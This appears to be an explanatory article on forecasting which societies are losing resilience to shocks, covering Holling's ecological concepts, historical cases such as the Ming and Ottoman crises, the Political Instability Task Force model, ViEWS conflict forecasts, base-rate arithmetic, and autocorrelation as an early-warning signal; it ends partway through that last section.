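# Forecasting Which Societies Are Losing Resilience to Shocks, Including Shocks from AI

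## What it means for a society to lose resilience

Societal resilience is a society's ability to maintain or recover its main functions, such as supplying food, keeping order and raising taxes, when a shock hits. A shock is a sudden or fast-growing disturbance, such as a drought, an invasion, a financial crash or a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Historians, archaeologists, ecologists and political scientists have long studied why some societies withstand shocks and others do not. A smaller group of researchers tries to tell in advance which societies are becoming fragile.

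The Ottoman Empire and Ming China faced similar shocks with different outcomes. In the 1590s the Ottomans went through the worst drought in their empire's history, along with famine, disease and armed rebellion in Anatolia. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett et al., 2023) cites population losses of 50% or more in some regions, yet the state lasted another three centuries. Ming China went through drought, famine, epidemics and rebellion in the 1630s and 1640s. The dynasty fell in 1644, when rebels took Beijing and the emperor hanged himself.

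Hoyer and colleagues attribute the Ottomans' survival partly to irrigation works and relief systems that the state kept running, and partly to the deaths and displacement themselves, which eased the demand for land and food. But the two shocks were only roughly alike, so a difference in resilience may explain only part of why the Ottomans survived and the Ming fell. *One Drought and One Volcanic Eruption Influenced the History of China* ranks the late Ming drought as the most severe in China in a thousand years. The Ming also faced a Manchu army on the northern frontier and a shortage of imported silver that left peasants unable to pay what they owed, according to W. W. Norton's *Comparative Perspectives on Climate Change*, a textbook account of the two empires.

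### Speed of return and size of shock

"Resilience" has two main senses, a distinction that comes from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) used "stability" for how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance, and "resilience" for how much disturbance it can absorb and still persist. Many later writers call the first "engineering resilience" and the second "ecological resilience". Usage is loose enough that Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling social resilience*, explain Holling's resilience with the words he used to define stability.

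A system can have much more resilience than stability, or the reverse. Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on fir trees in eastern Canada. It is very rare for decades, then multiplies after a run of dry years and destroys the mature fir. There have been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest is unstable, but the outbreaks keep fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and the forest, the budworm and its predators have all persisted. The commercial fish of the North American Great Lakes, by contrast, lived in a sheltered environment and kept fairly constant numbers, but had little ability to survive a new kind of stress.

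Holling was writing about forests and fish, so his point applies to countries only by analogy. Still, it is a reason not to treat calm as evidence of strength. A country with heated elections and frequent changes of government may be getting regular practice at absorbing conflict, while a calm country may just not have faced a serious shock for a while.

### The ball in the basin

A ball at the bottom of a bowl illustrates both senses. The ball's position is the current state of the system, and a shock is a push. After a small push, the ball rolls back. Holling drew his bowl with a slice cut out of one side, so that a ball pushed far enough goes over the lip of the gap and does not return. In his drawing, this meant extinction. In other cases, the ball lands in a neighbouring basin, meaning the system settles into a different way of working.

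The ball returns faster when the walls near the bottom of the bowl are steeper. The width of the bowl and the height of its lip determine how hard a push the ball can take without escaping. Holling proposed measuring resilience by this width and height, though he conceded that doing so takes an immense amount of knowledge about a system, which researchers seldom have.

A system can lose resilience while its visible condition stays the same. From 1898 to 1940, fishermen on Lake Michigan caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year, with some fluctuation. Catches then rose noticeably for four years, but by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The immediate cause seems to have been the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built, but lampreys were still very scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling proposed that decades of heavy fishing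 had worn down the population's ability to withstand any extra loss. Nobody could have seen this from the annual catch, which was among the highest on record in the last good years.

A short equation, standard in textbooks on dynamical systems, shows how this can happen:

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system and a stands for slow background conditions, with larger values more favourable. When a is positive, the system rests at x = √a and the point of no return is at x = −√a, so the largest sudden push it can survive is 2√a. Its rate of recovery from a very small push is also 2√a, and the depth of the basin from bottom to lip is (4/3)a^(3/2). If conditions worsen until a is a quarter of what it was, the survivable push and the recovery rate both halve, and the depth falls to an eighth. The resting point moves down smoothly as a falls, with no jump to alert anyone, and the basin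 disappears when a reaches zero.

In this model, the two senses of resilience decline together. This is why some researchers treat slower recovery from small disturbances, called critical slowing down, as a sign that a system can no longer survive large ones. The budworm forest shows that the two don't move together in every system.

### Tipping points

The lip of the bowl represents a tipping point, a threshold past which a change reinforces itself and the system no longer returns to its old state unaided. Lake Erie's herring, for example, crashed in the early 1920s under heavy fishing and stayed scarce after the fishing eased, even though the water did not seriously deteriorate until later.

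Researchers disagree about what else the term "tipping point" should require. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder et al., 2026) found that some definitions allow gradual change, while others require a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and a lasting result. It concludes that abruptness alone is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a stock market that falls 20% in a day and recovers within the year has changed abruptly without passing a tipping point.

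They also describe three ways a system can tip. In terms of the ball, conditions can worsen until the basin disappears, a run of random pushes can knock the ball out of a basin that is still there, or the basin can move sideways faster than the ball can follow. In the third case, the system could have kept up with the same change if it had come more slowly. A forecaster watching for a shallower basin could miss a society at risk from the pace of change or from bad luck.

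It is unclear how well this picture fits human societies. Schweitzer and colleagues doubt that very volatile social groups have an equilibrium to return to. Searches for social thresholds have had mixed results. Early studies of "white flight", in which white residents left American neighbourhoods as black families moved in, found no universal threshold. Krueger and colleagues report that later studies did find thresholds, but that these differed between cities and their link to racial attitudes weakened over the decades. A threshold found in one society is therefore a poor guide to thresholds in others.

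### Trigger and pressure

Fishing and the lamprey together caused the collapse of the Lake Michigan trout. Fishing was the pressure, which built up slowly and left the trout vulnerable to a later event. The lamprey was the trigger, the event that set off the crisis. Holling judged that without the lamprey, something else would have caused the collapse, perhaps a shift in climate or a new competitor.

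Scholars of revolution make the same distinction. Structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed, explains revolutions and civil wars by slow changes in the population, the elites and the state. Peter Turchin's *Research Framework*, an outline of the theory, credits Goldstone's 1991 book with comparing revolutions to earthquakes, in which strain builds along a fault over a long time until a small slip releases it.

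Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, argue that specific triggers are difficult and perhaps impossible to predict, whereas popular hardship, rivalry among elites and weak state finances build up slowly enough to measure and project. Turchin (2011), in *Social Tipping Points and Trend Reversals*, gives the example of the Tunisian fruit vendor who set himself on fire, an act nobody could have forecast. Forecasters can more reasonably predict that the pressures behind an uprising will rise over a decade, without giving a date for the uprising itself.

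Hoyer and colleagues compare the first and second halves of China's Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming. This is a better comparison than the one between the Ottomans and the Ming because the society stays the same. Serious droughts and famines in the earlier period caused little turmoil because the state ran granaries and moved grain to people who needed it. Nineteenth-century shocks were broadly similar, but by then the population had outgrown the farmland, corruption had depleted the granaries, and the examination system had produced a large class of educated men without official posts. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, led the Taiping rebellion of 1850–1864, often described as the bloodiest civil war in history. Britain and other foreign powers also added a strain that earlier emperors had not faced, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of lost resilience.

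The earthquake comparison has limits. As Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge, pressure helps produce its own triggers, because protests and assassinations are more likely in an angry society. A single drought can be both a trigger and a source of pressure, setting off a revolt this year and leaving the treasury empty when the next shock comes. People can also relieve social pressure deliberately, which they can't do with a fault line. Hoyer et al. (2025) examined societies where reform prevented the worst outcomes after violence had already begun, including early Republican Rome and mid-nineteenth-century England and Russia.

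### Collapse and transformation

A transformation is a lasting change in how a society is organised. A collapse is a transformation in which a society rapidly loses complexity (specialised roles, ranks and institutions), population or state functions. The end of a dynasty may be a collapse or only a transformation.

China's experience in 1644 is hard to classify. An estimated 300,000 people died in Beijing's inner city, and the Ming dynasty fell. But the Manchu conquerors who founded the Qing kept the civil service examinations and the Confucian codes, and according to W. W. Norton's account, China's territory, population and economy all grew under them in the following century. Researchers who ask only whether the regime survived will count the Ottomans as a success and the Ming as a failure, though the number of deaths in central Anatolia might make them less sure about the Ottomans.

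Sometimes people seem to have left a state on purpose. Monte Albán, a Zapotec hilltop city in southern Mexico, dominated the Oaxaca Valley for more than a thousand years and then shrank in the ninth century CE. Hoyer and colleagues favour a newer reading of this decline, in which residents chose to leave a city that had become more unequal, with drought perhaps giving them a further reason to go. Elite houses had been getting larger relative to ordinary ones, and images of individual rulers had become more prominent. As Monte Albán emptied, several other settlements in the valley grew, including some in the driest parts, and Zapotec language and religion carried on. Some scholars instead call the decline a civilisational collapse and blame drought and war.

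If that is right, many of Monte Albán's subjects may have gained when its rulers lost power. A state takes taxes and labour as well as providing order, and people who give it more than they get back may be better off without it if they can leave. The evidence is limited, because the size of settlements shows where people moved but much less about how they lived afterwards. Some populations also have nowhere to go. Where a city depends on distant grain or a central water supply, the failure of the state can kill people long before anything replaces it.

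### Resilience of what, to what, and for whom

"Resilient" is an incomplete description until someone says what is supposed to survive. The attacks on New York on 11 September 2001 cut transatlantic cables and knocked out an exchange that handled 70% of transatlantic internet traffic. Schweitzer and colleagues recount that global routing was working normally again within hours because traffic took other paths. The service was resilient even though the hardware was not.

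The kind of shock matters as much. The same system, they note, may withstand an earthquake but fail against a disease. Full granaries can feed a country after a bad harvest but won't stop a run on its banks. A rich modern economy can replace a failed harvest with imports, but it buys them on credit, so a banking crisis could hurt its food supply more than a drought would. Both coping capacity (the means to respond during a shock) and adaptive capacity (the means to reduce later shocks) vary with the hazard.

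A claim about resilience needs to specify who recovers and over what time span. The Ottoman state survived while parts of Anatolia lost half their people. A system can also return to near-normal from day to day while losing the ability to do so over decades.

### What historians and complexity theorists contribute

Historians and archaeologists supply dated cases, arguments about causes, and a judgement of how far to trust the sources. Dates alone can rule out a cause. Shi Huang's *Did volcanic eruptions ruin China's Ming dynasty and undermine Qing* recounts historians' long debate over whether eunuch rule, factions among officials, peasant uprisings or the Manchus did most to end the Ming. Climate researchers have now added the eruption of Mount Parker in the Philippines as a possible cause. The study Shi Huang reports dates the eruption to 1640, while *One Drought and One Volcanic Eruption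 Influenced the History of China* dates it to 1641. The drought began in 1637, so on either date the eruption could have worsened it but not started it.

Judging the quality of sources matters most when they record nothing. Hoyer and colleagues have gathered more than 150 past crises, and for a few of them they list no uprising, civil war or other violent outcome. They note that such events may have happened without leaving a trace in the surviving sources. A century with no recorded violence may have been peaceful, or its records may have been lost, and only someone who knows the documents can say which is more likely.

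Complexity theorists model systems of many interacting parts. Their main tools are thresholds, feedbacks (in which a change strengthens or weakens itself) and networks (which determine where trouble spreads). One simple model from physics treats a material as a bundle of fibres under load. When a fibre breaks, the others take up its share, and some of those may break in turn. Such a chain of failures is called a cascade, and the risk that it spreads until the whole system stops working is called systemic risk. Krueger and colleagues describe how the outcome depends on how much the fibres vary in strength. If all are equally strong, the bundle can fail at once with no warning. With moderate variation, the cascades get larger as the final break approaches. With very wide variation, the damage builds gradually and there is no single breaking point. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of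 how people join a crowd or adopt a new habit has the same structure.

Combining the two kinds of work is difficult, as Büntgen (2026) observes of research on volcanoes, climate and society. Models reach general results by leaving out institutions and power, which are often what a historian would point to first. Researchers also disagree about how much a model can cover. Schweitzer and colleagues think a whole modern society is far too complex for formal modelling, and confine their work to teams and small organisations. Turchin and Korotayev model entire countries with three compartments (the population, the elites and the state) and have published forecasts that others can check.

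## Setting the question and starting from the base rate

For others to be able to check a forecast, its question must specify in advance the society, the outcome, the deadline and the source used to judge the result. "Is Peru becoming fragile?" specifies only the society. Two forecasters who gave opposite answers could both claim to be right, one by citing any protest in the next thirty years and the other by citing Peru's continued existence.

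### Writing a question that can be settled

Defining the outcome usually takes the most work. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010) provides definitions that a forecaster can borrow. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues wrote it while working for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. It defines a civil war as a conflict involving state forces that kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year, and it dates the start to the first year that deaths reach 100. An "adverse regime change" is a sudden loss of authority by a state's central institutions, or their replacement by a more radical or undemocratic regime. The usual sign is a fall of six or more points within three years on the 21-point Polity scale, which runs from autocracy to democracy. The contested break-up of Yugoslavia in 1991 counts as an adverse regime change,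 but the negotiated division of Czechoslovakia in 1993 does not. The definitions also cover genocides and "politicides", which are campaigns of extreme violence against political opponents.

With their help, the question about Peru might become:

> Will Peru have an onset of political instability between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028? An onset is either (a) a new conflict involving state forces that causes at least 100 deaths in 2027 or 2028 and at least 1,000 by the end of 2031, or (b) a fall of six or more points on the Polity scale that begins in 2027 or 2028 and takes no more than three years. The source for (a) is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's death totals, and the source for (b) is the Polity dataset. If either is discontinued, three named specialists on Peru will apply the same definitions. The question settles on 31 December 2032.

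The window closes in 2028, but we may not know the result for another four years, because a war can start in one year and reach its thousandth death much later.

Naming the source matters because death counts differ between sources. The *Håvard Hegre* news page of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes a study in *The Lancet* that put the death toll of the conflict in Gaza significantly above what local health authorities had recorded. In Peru, a few dozen uncounted deaths could determine whether a conflict passed the threshold of 100 deaths.

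Political instability is also a broader category than collapse. Goldstone and colleagues' list of episodes includes France in June 1958, when the Fourth Republic gave way to de Gaulle, and the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, the worst years of the conflict in Northern Ireland. Food supplies and tax collection continued in both countries. Forecasters use political instability partly because it has happened often enough to study statistically, whereas very few modern central states have stopped working altogether, as Somalia's did in the early 1990s.

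### The base rate

The base rate is how often the outcome happens in comparable cases. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 onsets of instability between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), a rate of 1.9%. About half of the episodes combined several kinds of instability, and another 44 were adverse regime changes alone. For the Peru question, 1.9% is slightly too high because it includes some secessions and revolutions that fit neither (a) nor (b).

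Deciding which cases are comparable takes judgement. Peru appears twice on the list, for a regime change in October 1968 and for a long conflict from 1982 to 1997. Leaving out the conflict years, when no new episode could begin, Peru had two onsets in about 34 years, or 6% a year, which is three times the global rate. But two events are too few for a precise estimate, and are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. It seems sensible to start from the global rate and raise it a little.

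The global figure also changes over time. There were 35 onsets in the decade from 1965 to 1974 and 17 in the nine years from 1995 to 2003, even though the number of independent countries had grown. A forecaster who used the rate from the Cold War decades would have expected too many crises around 2000.

### From an annual hazard to a ten-year probability

Statisticians call an annual probability of this kind a hazard rate. It is the chance that the event happens in a given year, provided that it hasn't happened already. To get through ten years without an onset, a country has to get through each of them in turn. If the hazard h stays constant, the chance of doing so is (1 − h)^10, and the chance of at least one onset is

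P = 1 − (1 − h)^10

With h at 1.9%, the ten-year probability is 17.5%. Adding up the ten annual hazards gives 19%, which is close, but the sum is far too high when hazards are high. At 10% a year, the ten-year probability is 65%, while addition gives 100%. For the two-year window in the Peru question, a hazard of 1.9% gives a probability of 3.8%.

When the hazard changes from year to year, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of survival instead. If a few fragile countries face much of the risk every year, fewer than 17.5% of all countries will have an onset in a decade, because some onsets will be repeats in the same countries.

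### Whether states become more fragile with age

The formula treats a state's two-hundredth year as no riskier than its tenth. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on premodern states using survival analysis, which biologists use to study deaths and engineers use to study mechanical failures. For each age, the analyst calculates the hazard, which is the share of states reaching that age that ended soon afterwards. If 300 states reached the age of 50 and three ended within the next year, the hazard at 50 would be 1%. If a state's age made no difference to its risk of ending, the hazard would be the same at 50 as at 250.

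Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, described the data in a BBC article that the Bangladesh Post also ran as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team used 324 states from the Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset, covering 2000 BC to AD 1800, and 291 polities from Seshat, a database of past societies. In both datasets, a polity's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

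Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* notes that a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so very few people live past 100. A state's risk of ending seems to level off instead, and a few states last for millennia.

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes an earlier study of 42 empires, in which Samuel Arbesman found that an empire was just as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The two results may be compatible, because a gradual rise in risk would be hard to tell apart from chance with only 42 lifespans.

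*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), Resilience's commentary on the research, explains that the risk of a state ending stops rising after 200 years, but its title makes the finding easy to misread as an expiry date. An average lifespan of 200 years would not show that states become more likely to end as they age. If every state had the same 0.5% chance of ending every year, whatever its age, the average lifespan would still be 200 years, and 37% of states would last longer.

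A rising hazard also does not mean that an old state is about to end. Suppose, for illustration, that the annual hazard rose from 0.2% in a state's youth to 0.8% at two centuries. The probability of ending within ten years would rise from about 2% to just under 8%, so the old state would still have a better than 90% chance of surviving the decade.

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer and colleagues take the rise as the first quantitative support for the idea that states lose resilience over time. They argue that conquests, coups and droughts have received plenty of attention as causes of collapse, but that whatever shapes a state's resilience to them matters just as much. The shocks are the triggers, and whatever weakens resilience is the pressure. Lifespans alone can't identify that pressure, and the candidates include growing inequality, damage to the land, extractive institutions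 and increasing complexity.

Old states may keep weakening despite the plateau. If states differ in strength from the start, the weak ones end early, which lowers the average risk among the survivors even as each one weakens. *Explaining mortality rate plateaus* (Weitz and Fraser, 2001) offers another explanation, from biology. In its model, an organism's vitality drifts downward with random fluctuations, and the organism dies when its vitality first falls to a fatal threshold. The population's death rate plateaus even though every member keeps declining.

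In their model, anything that starts at a safe distance from the edge takes time to drift there, so the hazard would start low and rise for a while even if only chance moved it. Some of the early rise that Scheffer and colleagues found could come from this delay rather than from a steady loss of resilience.

### How endings are dated and which states enter the data

MOROS dates the end of a state using the periods on which historians broadly agree, with no numerical threshold, and Kemp acknowledges that experts may disagree about what counts as an ending. A change of political form can count, such as Rome's from republic to empire, and so can a Chinese dynasty's fall to a coup or an internal warlord. By that convention, 1644 is an ending for China, although the civil service examinations and much else continued under the Qing.

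The eastern Roman Empire shows how much the choice of end date can change a state's measured lifespan. Its end can be dated to 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, to 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided up the empire's territory, or to the seventh century, when it lost much of its land to the Islamic caliphates. Counting from 395, a common starting date, it lasted 1,058 years, 809 years or around 250 years.

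The researchers checked some of this by using upper and lower estimates for the dates. Bangladesh Post's reprint adds that the pattern held when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because of succession disputes. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, describes a stricter version of MOROS in which a state ends only when it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years. Even this version doesn't distinguish a conquest that didn't disrupt most people's lives from one that emptied the cities. So the result is about how long political units last, which is only indirect evidence about societal resilience.

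The selection of states for the dataset is a bigger worry, because it could produce the pattern in question. To qualify for MOROS, a state needed institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler, and continuous rule over a territory larger than one city. A conquest that collapsed when the conqueror died would not meet the first condition. Short-lived states also leave fewer records and have fewer encyclopaedia entries. If many of these states are missing, young states look safer than they were, and the hazard appears to climb from a low start. But this bias should mostly affect the first few decades of a state's life, so it is unlikely to explain a rise that continues for two centuries.

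Long-lived states are also missing. Kemp and a colleague dropped 30 polities, including the Papal States, the Maya and the Zapotec, because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. No city-states are included.

Agreement between MOROS and Seshat is reassuring, but less so than if the two were independent. Seshat was one of the four main sources Kemp used to build MOROS, so some errors will be in both.

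### Whether the pattern holds for modern states

Evidence on modern countries mostly suggests the opposite, that older states are more stable. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* compares the age of states since independence with an index of unrest for 1919–2015. The youngest tenth, under nine years old, had the highest average unrest. States aged 25 to 35 had just over a fifth as much, and those over 200 years old had less than a thirtieth. States aged 140 to 205 were the exception, being less stable than the trend predicted. Many of them were Latin American countries with a long history of military coups.

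These figures probably overstate how much age matters. The index counts unrest per million people, so one riot weighs far more in a small country than in India. The reported correlation of 0.81 also comes from ten group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual countries, so age would predict any one country's unrest much less accurately.

The conflict with the premodern results may arise partly because the studies measure different outcomes. Scheffer and colleagues measured whether states ceased to exist, and a new country can survive years of riots. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, suggests another explanation. In some countries, it found a U-shaped failure rate, in which risk starts high, falls and stays flat for a period, then rises as a government loses legitimacy. If MOROS lacks many of the states that failed early, it would show only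 the later part of such a curve.

A third view is that risk falls with age. *Theories and Models*, a survey of ideas about societal collapse, describes Nassim Taleb's claim that the longer ventures and civilisations have survived, the longer they can expect to last. So there are respectable arguments for risk rising, falling or staying flat with age. Scheffer expects modern societies to share the mechanisms that weakened old ones, such as perceived unfairness and scarcity, and that may be right. But a forecaster asked about Peru in 2028 should let the country's age move the estimate very little, and look for measures with a track record on modern countries.

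### The Task Force model

The model that Goldstone and colleagues built for the Political Instability Task Force has such a record. It uses four variables to estimate which countries will have an onset of political instability two years ahead.

Because onsets are rare, the researchers borrowed the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each country that had an onset with three randomly chosen stable countries from the same region and year. When an African country became unstable in 1969, for instance, they compared its condition in 1967 with the condition that year of three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. They had 117 usable onsets and 351 controls, and they drew the controls three times to check that the results didn't depend on the draw.

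They then looked for the smallest set of variables that best separated the two groups. Matching by region and year prevented the model from succeeding merely because Africa had more wars than Europe. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an onset with and without each condition.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 (13.5–101) |
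| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16.0) |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 (2.2–17.8) |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (0.7–10.2) |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | 25th percentile | 6.6 (2.9–14.9) |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Three or fewer | 22.0 (3.4–142) |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) |

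Regime type was the strongest predictor. "Factionalism" means sharply polarised, winner-take-all competition between blocs, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s or Thailand before its 2006 coup. A country that held competitive elections amid factionalism had far higher odds of an onset than a full autocracy with similar infant mortality, neighbours and treatment of minorities. The intervals are wide, so the evidence that this regime type is dangerous is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 37.

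Many familiar explanations, including inequality, ethnic diversity, dependence on oil, inflation and rates of urbanisation, did not improve the model once it included these four variables. The researchers also tried neural networks, which did not do substantially better than the simple regression. They suggest viewing the result as a model of resilience, since the same few conditions preceded both civil wars and bloodless coups. It may be easier to find what stable countries have in common than to find a common cause of every crisis.

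James Vreeland objected that the argument was partly circular. The people who code the Polity data consider low-level political violence when they label a country factional, so the model would partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model, and the effect of regime type didn't shrink. This answers his objection well, but coders who know that a country later became unstable may still be more inclined to call its earlier politics factional.

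### How accurate the model was

To turn scores into predictions, the researchers chose a cut-off that made the error rate about equal for countries that became unstable and countries that didn't. The model then correctly classified about 80% of the first group and 82% of the second. A model using a rival set of variables from James Fearon and David Laitin, two political scientists who study civil war, correctly classified about 71% of each. When predicting four years ahead instead of two, the Task Force model's accuracy fell to 75%.

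A harder test used every eligible country from 1995 to 2004. For each year, the researchers estimated the model on earlier data only and ranked the countries by risk. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 were in countries ranked in the top fifth two years before, and 14 of those were in the top tenth. Of the 1,225 country-years without an onset, 81% fell outside the top fifth.

This was not quite a real forecast, because the researchers had chosen their variables and regime categories after examining data up to 2003, including data from the years the model was supposed to predict. Four of the onsets were identified only in a later update, and the model had put three of them in the top fifth. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish much.

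In the paper's matched samples, 87% of the country-years with the highest scores had an onset two years later. But the researchers had built those samples so that a quarter of all cases were onsets, so 87% is not the real-world rate. From 1995 to 2004, the actual top tenth by score had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11%.

If that 11% annual risk persists, the hazard formula gives a 45% chance of an onset within five years and about 70% within ten. Goldstone and colleagues got nearly the same figures by tracking countries after they entered the top tenth. Almost half had an onset within five years, and nearly 70% did within ten. Some apparent false alarms were therefore warnings that came early.

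Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model on different periods and found that its predictive power varied a great deal. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade the original paper had used for validation, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies the model had rated as fairly safe, did not account for the whole decline. Two other forecasting efforts, one for nonviolent uprisings and one for armed conflict, had similar trouble.

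Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, no list of risk factors will stay accurate indefinitely, and a forecaster in 2026 should treat the model's 80% as closer to its best performance than to its typical one. The model's central finding about polarised partial democracies may still be useful, but forecasters need to check it against recent onsets of instability before relying on it.

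### Forecasting deaths with ViEWS

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by PRIO and Uppsala University, continually updates its forecasts. Uppsala University describes them as monthly forecasts that reach up to three years ahead. They cover countries worldwide. For Africa and the Middle East, they also cover grid squares of half a degree of latitude and longitude, or about 55 kilometres across at the equator.

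The Task Force model estimates each country's risk of crossing a threshold. ViEWS instead forecasts how many people will die, and its *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) explains this change and presents the new model. Forecasting a number avoids arguments over where to set the threshold, since 99 and 101 deaths are nearly the same outcome. It also allows forecasts for countries already at war, which the Task Force model leaves out.

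In December 2025, ViEWS projected that Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria would have the most battle-related deaths in 2026. PRIO (2025) reported that the projection for Ukraine was below the 59,600 deaths recorded there so far in 2025, and that the one for Sudan was below about 7,200. PRIO acknowledges that the forecasts tend to be conservative. This is partly because they average over possible futures, including some in which the war ends, which lowers the figure even if continued fighting is the most likely outcome. The Sudan projection had more than doubled within a month, so a quoted ViEWS forecast should include its month of issue.

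An expected death toll can leave out most of what a planner needs to know. A toll of 100 could mean that about 100 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of a war that kills 10,000 and otherwise nobody dies. The two situations call for different preparations. The main public test of such forecasts therefore invited researchers to submit a probability distribution over the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and sets out the metrics and benchmark models for judging the entries. PRIO announced results in February 2025.

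A contest of this kind ranks forecasting models against one another and against simple rules, such as predicting that next month will resemble last month. The comparison with simple rules is informative because they are hard to beat, since wars tend to persist and peaceful countries tend to stay peaceful. But the contest doesn't produce a hit rate that can be compared with the Task Force's 80%, and a good average score could come largely from predicting continued peace in peaceful countries. For a forecaster interested in lost resilience, the most informative cases are peaceful countries where fighting suddenly starts.

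In a report on the project, PRIO (2026) gave it the top mark for ensuring accuracy and reliability, citing peer review and a validation process whose code is public. PRIO assigned this mark itself, so the public code is more useful to outsiders, who can use it to check the forecasts independently.

Battle deaths are also an imperfect proxy for the loss of a society's main functions. Ukraine had far more of them than Sudan in 2025, yet its government kept paying pensions and running trains, while much of Sudan had no working state. ViEWS can help with part (a) of the Peru question, which covers armed conflict, but it is of little use for forecasting whether an elected president will close the congress without violence.

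### What a warning is worth when crises are rare

Suppose 2% of countries have a crisis in a given year, and a test is right 80% of the time, both for countries heading into a crisis and for countries that aren't. If the test flags a country, the chance of a crisis there is about 7.5%, though many people would put it at 80%.

Counting cases makes this clear. Out of 1,000 country-years, 20 have a crisis, and the test flags 16 of them. The other 980 don't, but the test wrongly flags a fifth of those, which is 196. There are 212 flags in all, and 16 out of 212 is 7.5%. In general, with a base rate b, a share s of crises that the test catches, and a share f of stable cases that it wrongly flags, the probability of a crisis after a flag is

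P = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The Task Force's results for 1995–2004 match this almost exactly. The model's top fifth contained 18 onsets and 233 country-years without one, so 7.2% of the warnings were followed by an onset in the forecast year.

The warnings were still informative. Only 3 of the 995 country-years outside the top fifth had an onset (0.3%), so a flagged country was about 24 times as likely to have an onset as an unflagged one. Overall accuracy obscures this, because predicting stability for every country in every year would have been right 98% of the time, against 81% for the model, but would have missed all 21 crises.

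A warning is more likely to be correct where crises are common. If the base rate were 20%, as it might be among countries chosen because they already had several problems, the same 80% test would give a 50% chance of a crisis after a flag. This holds only if the test is still 80% accurate within that group. It may not be, because telling troubled countries apart is harder than telling a troubled country like Somalia from a stable one like Norway.

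For Peru, a flag from a test of this quality would raise the annual hazard from about 2% to 7.5%. If the higher hazard applied in both years, the chance of an onset within the two-year window would rise from about 4% to 14%. Without a flag, the two-year chance would fall to about 1%. The test would have to be much more specific for a flag to mean an even chance of an onset in a single year. With a 2% base rate, a test that still caught 80% of crises could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of stable countries, compared with the 19% flagged by the Task Force model.

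## Measuring whether a society recovers more slowly

The Task Force model and ViEWS estimate risk from a country's regime, neighbours and recent wars. Another approach uses only the ups and downs of a society's ordinary activity. If critical slowing down occurs in societies, slower recovery from a poor harvest or a local feud could reveal that a society is becoming fragile, even when nobody knows why.

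Researchers can rarely measure recovery time directly. Doing so requires a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of when the system is back to normal (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024, *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*). Most studies instead infer the speed of recovery from everyday fluctuations.

### A model of recovery

Let x be how far an activity such as house-building stands above or below its normal level in a given year. A fraction a of this year's deviation carries over into next year, and new disturbances add to it or offset it:

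x(next year) = a · x(this year) + noise

Here a lies between 0 and 1 and is a different quantity from the a that stood for background conditions in the earlier equation for the shrinking basin. The noise averages zero and is unrelated from one year to the next. This equation is a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) describe 1 − a as the share of a deviation that disappears at each step. After n years, a^n of the deviation remains, so its half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(a) years.

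Slower recovery should be visible in the data even if no single recovery is. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each year's value and the previous year's, equals a in this model. The variance follows from two rules: multiplying x by a multiplies its variance by a², and the variances of unrelated quantities add. If V is the variance of x and s² is the variance of the noise, then

V = a²V + s², which gives V = s² / (1 − a²)

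| a (lag-1 autocorrelation) | Half-life of a disturbance | Variance, if the noise variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 year | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 years | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 years | 50 |

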